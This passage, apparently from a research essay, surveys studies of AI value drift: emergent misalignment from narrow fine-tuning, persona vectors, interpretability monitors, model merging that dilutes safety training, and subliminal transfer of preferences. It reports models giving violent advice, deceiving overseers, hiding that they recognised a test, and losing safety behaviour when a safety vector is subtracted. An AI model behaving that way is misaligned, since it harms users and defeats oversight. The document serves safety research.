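Extra assumptions restore the split despite the proof. People routinely judge one another's aims and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. If the observer assumes that the branch cares about some result and reasons soundly about a choice this simple, only the first row of the table remains. That assumption may well be true of people who run a relief agency, but it is riskier for a language model, which can fail at simple tasks even when it succeeds at hard ones.

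Looking inside the agent might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think, given the odds, that she will win, or she may want to flatter him and think, given his confidence, that she will lose. If her brain ran a legible program, a reader could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were good, or estimated them from Bob's behaviour and called when they were bad. But the reader would have to know that the variable labelled "chance of winning" did track her chance of winning. Researchers who look inside language models have the same problem with labels.

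### Bad answers in one subject

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. When they asked the model about other subjects, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and called for the end of humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). This spread of bad conduct from a narrow task to unrelated questions is called *emergent misalignment*. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) reports that experts surveyed before the finding was published had not expected it.

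Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that neither produced the effect. The second comparison is more telling because those models learned to write the same insecure code, so the skill alone did not cause the effect. The main difference was whether the answer betrayed the person who asked for it, and a habit of betraying users applies well beyond programming.

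Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the effect in eight other subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each subject, with correct and incorrect answers. Training on the incorrect answers produced broad misalignment in every subject, while training on the correct ones did not. When a model trained on bad car advice was asked for ways to make money fast, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than blatant ones.

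The same team got a similar result from *reinforcement learning*, in which the model receives only a score for each answer, not examples to imitate. A score carries little information, so the team suggests that the training drew on something already present in the model. In a more realistic test, models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly misaligned, though they deceived and undermined their overseers more often.

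In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on medicine, law and computer security. When the training answers were subtly harmful, between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' replies to unrelated questions were misaligned. When the answers were good, the rate was no higher than half a per cent for any model. In the earlier formula for the gap in values, *s* stands for how strongly values respond to learning. These results suggest that *s* depends on what is learned, since it was close to zero for honest specialist work and large for work that harmed the user. A branch of a large mind that learns to test water properly may therefore keep its values, while learning to falsify the tests may damage other values as well as its honesty about water.

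Domingues and colleagues measured what else changes. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful sets of examples and tested them on 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out any question from the subject of the training. If *r* is the rate of bad answers before training and *r*′ the rate after it, the shift is

(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A model whose rate of bad answers rose from 20 to 60 per cent would score 0.5, because that is half the possible rise.

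| Model | Average shift in conduct | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
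| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The ability column averages scores on tests of science knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. In four of the six models with large shifts, conduct got much worse while ability hardly changed. This is evidence that conduct can be separated from ability, because training can change how a model treats people without making it much less able. The separation is only partial, since several models also produced many more confused answers. Conduct in one subject proved hard to separate from conduct in others.

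The last two rows show that the effect is not inevitable. The models in those rows are the newest in the group, though newer models did not do better throughout. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters alone, didn't reach enough of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture. They also ran each combination only once, so another run could change the order of models with similar scores.

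Bad behaviours also do not necessarily appear together. Pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues made standard typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most, four times the difference expected by chance. Models trained on insecure code had an average score of zero on those questions but became measurably more discriminatory, a change that a test using only the eight questions would have missed.

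A harmful answer also doesn't prove a harmful aim, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on bad advice sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona" in the reasoning they wrote out before answering. Such a model may have changed its role more than its values, although its advice is just as harmful to a user who follows it.

### Why the general change comes more easily

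Training a model on one subject could change its behavior in another if the two share parameters. Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful answers is *a* + *c* for programming and *a* + *m* for medicine, where *a* is shared and all three parameters start at zero. Training on insecure code raises the programming tendency to 1. Because *a* and *c* affect the result equally, training moves them equally, to 0.5 each. The medicine tendency therefore rises to 0.5, although none of the training examples mentioned medicine.

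In a narrow solution, *a* would stay at 0 and *c* would go to 1. Training instead moves both numbers halfway, because that is a smaller overall change. Developers could add medical questions with good answers, which hold *a* + *m* at zero and make medicine safe again. Training then settles at *a* = 1/3, *c* = 2/3 and *m* = −1/3, so the tendency in law, which the developers didn't think to include, still rises by 1/3.

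Real models have billions of parameters and are less tidy than this, but several experiments suggest the same thing. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, summarise work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that a generally misaligned model consistently reached a lower training error on the narrow task than a narrowly misaligned one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules to look for a narrow solution. None of their strong runs both behaved better outside the task and matched the usual training error. This doesn't prove that no narrow solution exists, but it suggests that ordinary training rarely finds one.

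*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spread further between subjects on tasks that the model had learned well. This may be because a well-learned task uses the same computation in every subject. In the arithmetic above, doubling the influence of *a* raises the spill into medicine from 0.5 to 0.8. The evidence is thin, since it comes from six artificial tasks. If the result holds more widely, the integration that lets a lesson from one branch of a large mind help all the others would also let a bad lesson harm them.

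The spread has limits, and Li and colleagues could predict them before training. They took 822 prompts from people's conversations with chatbots and measured how far the original model's activations on each prompt lay from its activations on the harmful training examples. After fine-tuning, the model gave the most harmful replies to the nearest prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. They averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts, so single prompts scatter more widely. The finding still suggests that a branch's values would change most on matters similar to its daily work, and that head office might miss the change if it asked only about matters far from that work.

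The format of the training data mattered almost as much as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises that carried the same message, and rewrote insecure code as advice. Across the models and data sets they tried, the programming versions caused about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. Vetter and colleagues found a similar effect with web pages about villains and domination. Training on the pages did not reliably misalign a model, but training on questions and answers that an AI had written from them did. Training a model to give bad answers seems to change it more than training it on text about bad people.

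Li and colleagues argue from the distance pattern that the models had not simply switched to an evil character. When they used the system prompt to make the original models evil, harmfulness on average did not depend on distance (the mean correlation was −0.08). But the argument is stronger for some of the four models than for others, because the correlation varied widely. In one model the evil prompt gave −0.66, almost exactly the figure for fine-tuning, and in another it gave +0.69.

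If general changes come easily, general repairs should too. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and removed the misalignment by training it on 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage (2026)* also found that a few good examples seemed to repair models at once, but this depended largely on the length of the answers. With the lengths evened out, models could go back and forth between misaligned and repaired. Other repairs only hide the problem, according to Dubiński and colleagues, as described by Domingues and colleagues. The models pass the usual tests but misbehave again when a prompt resembles their training.

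### Traits as directions

A different line of work looks for traits in a model's activations. In 2025 Chen and colleagues, in work from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced *persona vectors*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, which needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language:

1. Researchers collect replies in which the model shows the trait and replies in which it doesn't.
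2. They average the activations in each group.
3. They subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the persona vector.
4. To monitor the trait, they check how far the activations of a new reply point in that direction.
5. To strengthen or weaken the trait, they add or subtract a multiple of the vector while the model is running.

Suppose researchers recorded only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) in malicious replies and (1, 1) in kind ones. The vector would be the difference, (2, 0). A new reply whose first number was close to 3 would be suspect, and subtracting the vector would bring it back to about (1, 1). But if the model also used the first number to write dialogue for the villain of a novel, the subtraction would make that dialogue worse. Side effects like this are likely because concepts share neurons, and researchers would need to measure them even if the vector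 worked as intended.

Two teams did measure one side effect, incoherent answers. Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Out of 2.1 million directions in GPT-4o, they examined the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after harmful training and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective corresponded to a "toxic persona". Adding it misaligned the original model, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues added or subtracted each direction as strongly as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10 per cent or less.

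Vetter and colleagues applied the same limit to their four open models. Steering Gemma 3 27B along one direction made 62 per cent of its replies misaligned, compared with 35 per cent after the most harmful fine-tuning. Subtracting a feature from the misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B reduced the rate to about 1 per cent. Steering each model along 50 random directions had almost no effect, so the changes in conduct came from the chosen directions and not from interfering with the network in general.

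This is the best evidence that a trait can be changed apart from the rest, but the limit allowed up to one answer in ten to be incoherent. Misaligned models already gave some incoherent answers before steering, so steering did not cause all of these, but that rate would be unacceptable in a human auditor. The limit also applies only to coherence, so a steered model could meet it by writing fluently and still be worse at medicine.

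Each direction was also narrower than a general control for good and evil. Only a fifth of the directions that Vetter and colleagues judged promising caused misalignment. The three strongest in Gemma 2 produced different kinds of misalignment, from talk of world domination to rigid rules about how men and women should behave. Some directions that caused misalignment in an aligned model failed to remove it from a misaligned one.

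Li and colleagues found a worse failure, in which a correction derived from one copy of a model made another copy more misaligned. They fine-tuned one copy of the model Olmo on bad medical advice and another on insecure code, and computed a misalignment direction for each. The two directions were almost unrelated, with an average similarity of −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. On the standard questions, the medical copy gave misaligned replies 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the code-trained copy's direction raised it to 15.3 per cent. Directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice were much more alike, with a similarity of 0.77. A correction worked out on one part of a distributed mind might therefore work on a part that does similar work but make matters worse in a part that does something different.

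### Reading without a clean way to edit

Monitoring a trait requires a less specific direction than changing it does. If the model also uses the direction for villains in novels, a monitor will raise some false alarms, but it won't damage anything. Wang and colleagues could use the toxic-persona direction to tell misaligned models from healthy ones, and it sometimes revealed that a training procedure would cause misalignment before this was visible in the answers they sampled. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof doesn't apply here, because the researchers were looking at more than behaviour.

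In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) went beyond checking for traits listed in advance. They trained one copy of a model to describe its activations in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from the description, which works well only if the description carries enough information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its answer. Testers would also want to know whether an emulation that refuses a bribe represents the offer as a test.

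Alice's problem with labels remains, because the training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main cases with other methods. They also had AI agents investigate a model with a deliberately implanted fault, and the agents given the tool did better than those given the other methods tested.

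In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how these networks work. It now focuses on research that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, including monitors that read a model's internal activity. This change fits the distinction between the senses of separability, because a full account of the mechanism would come close to showing where values are and how to alter them, while a monitor only has to detect problems.

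Such monitors are becoming more necessary. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so inspectors learn less from what it writes. But a monitor also has to work on every retrained copy. The two Olmo copies began as the same model, but after they were fine-tuned on different material, the direction that marked misalignment in one did not help identify it in the other. A monitor tested thoroughly on one copy could therefore still give wrong results on another.

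## Copies of one AI model trained apart and recombined

Developers could merge the retrained copies back into one model to avoid testing a monitor on each copy. Hanson doubted that anyone could easily do this with emulations that had learned different trades, but the LessWrong commenter expected parts that kept pooling their knowledge to stay together. Engineers can now test both ideas because they routinely recombine language models. Some average the copies repeatedly during training, and others merge them once, after training. Most of this research measures only skill, such as predicting text or solving mathematics problems. A few experiments measure how models treat people or what the models prefer, which comes closer to measuring values.

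### Averaging every *H* steps

Large models train on thousands of processors, divided into groups that each hold a copy of the model and work through different text. Normally the copies exchange their corrections after every step, so they never differ. Engineers can also let them learn alone for longer:

1. A central computer sends the same parameters to every copy.
2. Each copy adjusts its parameters *H* times, using only its own data.
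3. Each copy sends back the total change.
4. The central computer averages the changes and applies the result to the shared parameters.
5. Every copy starts again from the new shared parameters.

Recombining the copies, like Shulman's reset, returns each one to a common state before it has changed much. But the common state changes each time and keeps part of what the copies have learned.

The method comes from *federated learning*, in which phones or hospitals keep their data private and send only changes to a model. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) shows that when participants' data differ, each one's training moves the model towards the parameters that best suit its own data, and the average of those parameters is generally not the best for the whole group. The paper calls this *client drift* and proves that it can slow training even when every participant joins every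 round and uses all its data for each step. Client drift is movement in parameters, whatever they encode, so it is not necessarily value drift.

### A worked example

Suppose that a single parameter, *x*, sets how cautious a model is. Copy 1 answers questions from hospitals and fits its data best at *x* = 1. Copy 2 writes advertisements and fits its data best at *x* = −1. Copy 1's error is (*x* − 1)² and copy 2's is ½(*x* + 1)². The total error is lowest at *x* = 1/3, where its slope, 2(*x* − 1) + (*x* + 1), is zero. This is closer to copy 1's best setting because a miss of a given size does twice as much harm in the hospital.

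Each training step moves *x* downhill by 0.1 times the slope. Copy 1 therefore closes 20 per cent of its distance from 1 with every step, and copy 2 closes 10 per cent of its distance from −1. If both start from a shared *x*, then after *H* steps they have reached

copy 1: 1 + 0.8^*H* × (*x* − 1)

copy 2: −1 + 0.9^*H* × (*x* + 1)

The process settles when the average of these two equals the *x* they started from, which happens at

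*x* = (0.9^*H* − 0.8^*H*) / (2 − 0.8^*H* − 0.9^*H*)

| Steps between averages (*H*) | Copy 1 just before averaging | Copy 2 just before averaging | Shared setting | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.75 | −0.27 | 0.24 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0.91 | −0.60 | 0.16 | 1.38 |
| 20 | 0.99 | −0.87 | 0.06 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.50 |

When the copies average after every step, copy 1's steeper slope pulls the result towards 1, as it should. When they average only after 100 steps, each copy has reached its own best setting well before then. The average then depends only on where each copy ended up, not on how much each setting mattered, so the hospital loses its extra weight.

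The two copies are identical after every round. Yet the recombined model has become less cautious than the combined data warrant, and the only thing that changed was how often the copies were recombined. A large mind's goals can therefore shift even when its parts are regularly brought into agreement.

Smaller steps reduce the problem but take longer. With steps of 0.01 and averaging after every 10, the copies settle at 0.31, close to the best point, but they need 31 rounds to cover 99 per cent of the distance to that setting, compared with four at the larger step size. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a correction instead, in which each copy keeps a record of its own usual pull and receives the average pull of all the copies. At every step, it subtracts its own usual pull and adds the average. At *x* = 1/3 the hospital's pull and the advertiser's pull are equal and opposite, so the average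 is zero and each copy's correction cancels its own pull exactly. Both copies then stay at 1/3, however long they work alone. The method requires sending a second set of numbers, as large as the model itself, back and forth.

### How long copies can train alone

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) applied rare synchronisation to language models. Eight copies of a model with 150 million parameters each trained for 500 steps between synchronisations. The central computer then combined their changes using a rule with momentum rather than a simple average, so that each update partly continued the previous ones. The resulting model had a *perplexity* of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for copies that did the same amount of computation but exchanged corrections after every step. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

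Training the copies apart for longer did surprisingly little harm. Averaging them every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity 2.9 per cent worse. When each copy randomly missed half of its synchronisations and continued from where it was, perplexity was 2.1 per cent worse. Douillard and colleagues had also sorted the text by subject, so that each copy read different material. The eight copies did about as well this way as with random shares of the text (perplexity of 15.02 against 15.08).

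That last result differs from the worked example, where different data caused all the trouble, probably because the example has only one parameter, which can't be 1 and −1 at once. A network with millions of parameters can probably store facts about cooking in one combination of them and facts about football in another. Douillard and colleagues suspect that larger models suffer less when their copies are averaged, for a similar reason. If so, this is more reassuring for skills than for values. A model can know both banking and shipping, but when a cautious answer and a bold one conflict, it has to choose. DiLoCo measured only how well the model predicted text, which doesn't show whether its copies would have agreed on such choices.

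*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that performance falls as the copies take more training steps between synchronisations (*H*), because they diverge further and their average moves away from the model that closely synchronised training would have produced.

Recent systems have loosened the coordination between copies more than they have lengthened the time the copies train apart. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a team at Google trained eight copies of a model divided into 24 fragments. A different fragment was averaged across the copies at each step, so each was averaged once every 24 steps. The copies run at their own speed, and one that breaks down can rejoin later, so there is usually no moment when all eight are identical. The team trained a 5-billion-parameter model while simulating the failures that 1.2 million chips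 would produce. The processors spent 88 per cent of their time on useful work, against 58 per cent for conventional training, and average scores on text tests were nearly equal (69.8 and 69.7). The method also matched conventional training at 9 billion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter run across four regions of the United States, over ordinary internet links, that matched the quality of training at a single site.

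The model's performance depends on which copies take part in each average. In one experiment, the Google team trained eight copies on processors of different speeds. The average score on image tasks was 25.7 when the central computer updated the model as soon as any one copy had reported, and 37.6 when it waited for all eight. Updating after a short grace period for more copies to report gave a score of 37.0 without leaving any processor idle.

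In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), the copies mix their parameters only approximately, which keeps the differences between them small but never eliminates them. The method tolerates some dissent by design, but this dissent consists of differences in parameters, and nobody checked how those differences affected the copies' behavior.

Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) report a more worrying result in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*. They trained a small chat model, with about 550 million parameters, on eight workers that synchronised every 100 steps. Learning looked smooth throughout the first stage, after which the model's benchmark score was 0.179, compared with 0.207 for a conventionally trained model. But further training for conversation hardly improved it. It scored 25 per cent on multiple-choice questions with four options, no better than guessing, while the conventional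 model scored 33 per cent. Its overall chat score was 0.016, compared with 0.119 for the conventional model.

Acker and colleagues then took the model from the first stage and gave it the later training with copies that synchronised at every step, but it did no better. The damage done while the copies trained apart remained, and they call it irreversible. They also say that it harms "alignment", by which they mean performance on benchmarks after chat training, so this too is a result about skill.

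The Google team, by contrast, reported that its method did not hinder later training. The two teams used different methods and models of different sizes, and Acker and colleagues expected the effect to shrink as models grow. Acker and colleagues' result is weak evidence against large-scale training of this kind, but better evidence that copies can score almost normally on the measure used to supervise them and still lack something that matters later.

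### Merging finished specialists

The bank auditor and the shipping auditor are harder to combine because they did not synchronize every few minutes, and each has finished learning its specialty. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the simplest way to combine such specialists. Researchers subtract the original model's parameters from each specialist's to get that specialist's *task vector*. They then add or average the task vectors and add the result to the original model's parameters, with no further training.

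Suppose two copies of a model with only two parameters are trained separately and then merged by averaging their changes. Training in mathematics changes the parameters of one copy by +1.5 and 0, and training in programming changes those of the other by −1.5 and +3. The average change is 0 and +1.5, so the merged model loses both changes to the first parameter and keeps half of the programming change to the second. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measure this kind of disagreement by the variance of the changes, which they call *interference*. Here it is 2.25 for both parameters, even though only the first was changed in opposite directions.

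Lee and colleagues tested 22 merges from four families of models, with up to eight specialists in each. Fifteen were harmless, but seven left a model substantially worse than the one from which its specialists had started. A merge of a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist, both built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, collapsed:

| Model | School mathematics solved | Harder mathematics solved | Programming tasks solved |
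|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 83.8% | 53.6% | 34.1% |
| Programming specialist | 82.4% | 41.4% | 59.8% |
| Plain merge of the two | 23.0% | 5.8% | 13.4% |
| Merge with the repair | 82.4% | 30.2% | 51.2% |

Lee and colleagues' repair first averages the task vectors, then deletes small changes and shrinks the rest, more severely in layers where the specialists disagreed more. The repaired model is a competent generalist, but it is worse at programming than the programming specialist and worse at hard mathematics than either parent model. They describe the destructive merges they repaired as ending up within measurement error of the *original* model. The repair therefore prevents damage largely by undoing much of the specialisation.

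They also tracked how two specialists diverged as one continued training on Japanese web pages and the other on medical abstracts. At a fixed learning rate, a score based on their interference rose roughly with the square root of the amount of training, so four times as much training about doubled it. A higher learning rate made each specialist better in its own field but pushed the pair past the point where plain averaging destroys the model. Lee and colleagues had predicted this from the parameters alone, and 12 of their 14 advance forecasts about merges were correct. An organisation could use such a forecast to recall its parts before they became impossible to merge.

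*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that task arithmetic, a merging method, improved steadily as the number of specialist models in the merge grew. In three of four model families, a merge of four or more reliably beat the best single specialist on average. However, *ResMerge* (2026) cautions that a merged model can score well on average and still perform much worse than one of the specialists in that specialist's own field. *MergeBench* (2025) compared eight merging methods and found that merged models still trailed a single model trained on all the tasks together.

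Another option is to keep the specialists whole and join them into a *mixture of experts*, a network that combines their contributions for each input. In *KALAVAI* (2026), each specialist became better than the original model in its own field and worse in the others. At 6.9 billion parameters, the mixture beat the original by about half a percentage point on average. Because the auditors stay separate, this approach preserves their different skills, and it would also preserve any differences in their values.

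These results all measure skill. They suggest that Hanson was right to doubt an easy merger, since plain averaging sometimes fails badly and even careful averaging loses some of the skill each copy learned. But emulations are not language models, and if Hanson is read as saying that separately trained minds can never be combined, that claim is wrong.

### When one parent lacks the safety training

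A merge can also dilute safety training. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) merged specialist models using several popular methods and found that bad conduct passed into the merged model along with expertise. They got better results when they generated examples of safe answers and optimised the merge for those as well as for the specialists' subjects. This in effect treats safety as one more skill to preserve, so it works only for conduct that someone has thought to include.

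*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) gradually merged two safety-trained models with their original versions from before that training. As the share of the original grew, scores for avoiding toxic text fell to about the original's level, between 43 and 60 per cent. The models' knowledge of hazardous subjects barely changed, and for one model its score stayed between 60 and 62 per cent. This is further evidence that a model's conduct can change considerably with little change in this kind of knowledge.

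People can also remove shared values from a model deliberately. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that anyone who can add a safety task vector to a model can also subtract it and recover an unsafe version. Subtracting a vector aggressively to remove a bias also often makes a model less fluent and less capable.

Safety training can survive merging even when another skill is lost. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a one-billion-parameter model. One learned to refuse disguised harmful requests and refused 88 per cent of them. The other learned to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-point scale and was right 77 per cent of the time. Because it had learned to answer with grades, it refused less than 1 per cent of the disguised requests. Four standard merging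 methods produced models that still refused 81 to 85 per cent of these requests but graded correctly at most 13 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The two task vectors hardly conflicted, since they were almost at right angles, with a similarity of 0.011 on a scale from −1 to 1. But refusal training had used about 262,000 examples, against 9,000 for grading, and had changed the parameters four to five times as much. When Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal examples to 9,000, three of the methods still destroyed the grading, though refusal fell to between 59 and 69 per cent. The fourth method partly reversed the outcome, and the merged model got 20 per cent of grades correct but refused only 29 per cent of attacks.

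The experiment measures refusing, which is a kind of conduct, and grading, which is closer to a skill. The blunt habit of refusing survived the merge, but the finer judgement needed for grading did not. This suggests a problem for large minds, because a merge tends to favour whichever part has changed the most, and a part may have changed a lot because it was busy, did unusual work or had drifted. The experiment used a single pair of small models, so it is too early to say that the result is general. *MAPES* (2026) similarly criticises existing methods for relying mainly on the size of each change, without considering which changes bring the model closer to the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Its own method tries to correct this.

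An ordinary safety check might also miss some of the damage. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes merged models whose replies to harmful prompts still passed a toxicity filter, even though their internal activity had moved away from the safe parent's.

### Merging different aims

Few experiments merge models that differ mainly in what they pursue. The clearest is in *LEMUR* (2026), which used a simulated running robot instead of a language model. Two teachers had the same two goals, but one weighted them 60 to 40 and the other 40 to 60. Researchers trained one controller for each teacher, starting both from the same parameters, and then blended the parameters in various proportions. None of the blends was an adequate compromise by the teachers' own scores, even though the teachers disagreed only mildly and the compromise was easy to describe.

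The researchers suspect that averaging works only while the networks stay in the same region of parameter space. Merging has had more success with language models, whose copies may stay closer together because they share a long first stage of training. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) lists earlier methods, such as Rewarded Soups, that blend language models trained on different rewards to reach new balances between those rewards.

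*VC-Soup* (2026) reports that conflicts between human values cause interference between the parameters of models trained on them. It finds that models merge better when each is trained only on examples where the values agree. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves out the hard cases, where values such as helpfulness and harmlessness recommend different answers. Those are the cases in which it matters most how the parts of a large mind would weigh one value against the other.

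### Preferences that travel through lists of numbers

So far the copies have shared parameters. They can also share data. Sharing facts doesn't by itself bring values into line, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues found an important exception, which they called *subliminal learning*. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers tell one copy of a model, the *teacher*, that it loves owls.
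2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and throw away any reply that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune another copy, the *student*, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often says that its favorite animal is the owl. A liking for owls is trivial, but it is a preference rather than a skill, so this is one of the few results here that bear directly on values. More serious traits can pass the same way. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that other researchers have transferred a statistically significant amount of misalignment from teacher to student.

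Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation based on a shift in activations, similar to a persona vector. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, which also slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. The student learns to write the same numbers most easily by shifting its own activations in a similar direction, and it acquires the preference for owls as a result. To test this, Blank and colleagues removed the direction from a teacher while leaving the instruction in place, and nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. Undoing the student's own shift removed more than half of the preference it had acquired. Students also did not learn to like animals whose direction had no influence on the original model, such as raccoons and giraffes.

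The explanation also accounts for the effect's main limit, which is that transfer is strongest when teacher and student come from the same base model. Different models represent owls and numbers in different ways, so one model's side effects have little influence on another. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different base models. In a variant where the teacher answers ordinary questions, preferences transfer more easily, but careful readers can often find traces of them in the answers.

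Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that it depends on fine-tuning only a small add-on to the model. In their tests, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model picked the wolf 98 per cent of the time when the prompt matched the one used in training, but less than 1 per cent when the prompt gave the model a different name.

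Feng and colleagues corrected part of this. After choosing the best learning rate for each size of add-on, they found that the smallest add-ons transferred the preference best. When trained on the same 25,800 lists of numbers, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student whose parameters were all free to change. Using more data strengthened the effect, as did penalties that kept students close to the original model. Students with every parameter free also acquired the preference when trained on orders of magnitude more data than a small add-on needs.

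Developers often use small add-ons and penalties to limit drift by keeping copies close to their original, but in these experiments those methods made hidden transfer easier. Simple tests may also miss this transfer. When asked for a favourite animal in one word, many students answered "Qwen", the name of the model, but they still mentioned their teacher's animal in stories and everyday answers.

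### Sharing that corrects and sharing that contaminates

Subliminal learning makes the LessWrong commenter's reply stronger than it was when sharing meant only sending reports. If copies of one base model train on one another's work, their preferences may become more alike without anyone having to identify those preferences or write them down. A head office could use this deliberately by keeping an untouched copy of the original and regularly training the branches on ordinary work that it produces. The effect seems likely to survive some specialisation, since Blank and colleagues found that the relevant directions still carried over between two models from the same family that had received different later training. It works only if the copies learn from the data by changing their parameters, so it would not affect a copy that merely reads a colleague's report and then forgets it.

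This pull acts on good and bad values alike. Suppose ten copies share their work, and nine have a drift score of 0 while the tenth has a score of 1. Suppose also, for simplicity, that training on the shared pool moves every copy to the average of the data. If each copy contributes a tenth of the pool, all ten end up at 0.1. The average drift is unchanged, but comparing the copies can no longer reveal it because they all have the same score. If the drifted copy writes half of the pool, all ten end up at 0.5. Its influence depends on how much it writes, much as the larger change prevailed when Choudhary and colleagues merged their models.

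The copies may not even converge on the sender's values. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that a student sometimes acquired a related preference more strongly than it acquired the teacher's. A branch trained on a loyal original's work could therefore end up with values close to the original's but not the same, and repeated rounds might increase the error.

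Reading the shared data would offer little protection, because in the strictest experiments the data that passed on preferences contained only numbers. Whoever recombines the copies would do better to record which copy produced each item, limit how much any one copy contributes, and compare the results with a saved original instead of with the other copies. They could also have a model built on a different base model check the work. Such a model would be much less likely to pick up a drifted copy's preferences from the data, but for the same reason, shared data would do little to keep its own values in line with those of the copies.

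## A company staffed by copies of one AI

A company can avoid the problems of recombining copies by never retraining them. Its workers then all run on the same parameters and differ only in their instructions and what they have seen so far. Developers already build teams this way from *agents*, which are language models that can take actions, such as sending emails or placing orders, over many steps. If identical copies share their aims, such a team should be almost free of the conflicts that the Forest Service spent decades trying to prevent through selection, training and inspection.

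### Why copies might make companies larger

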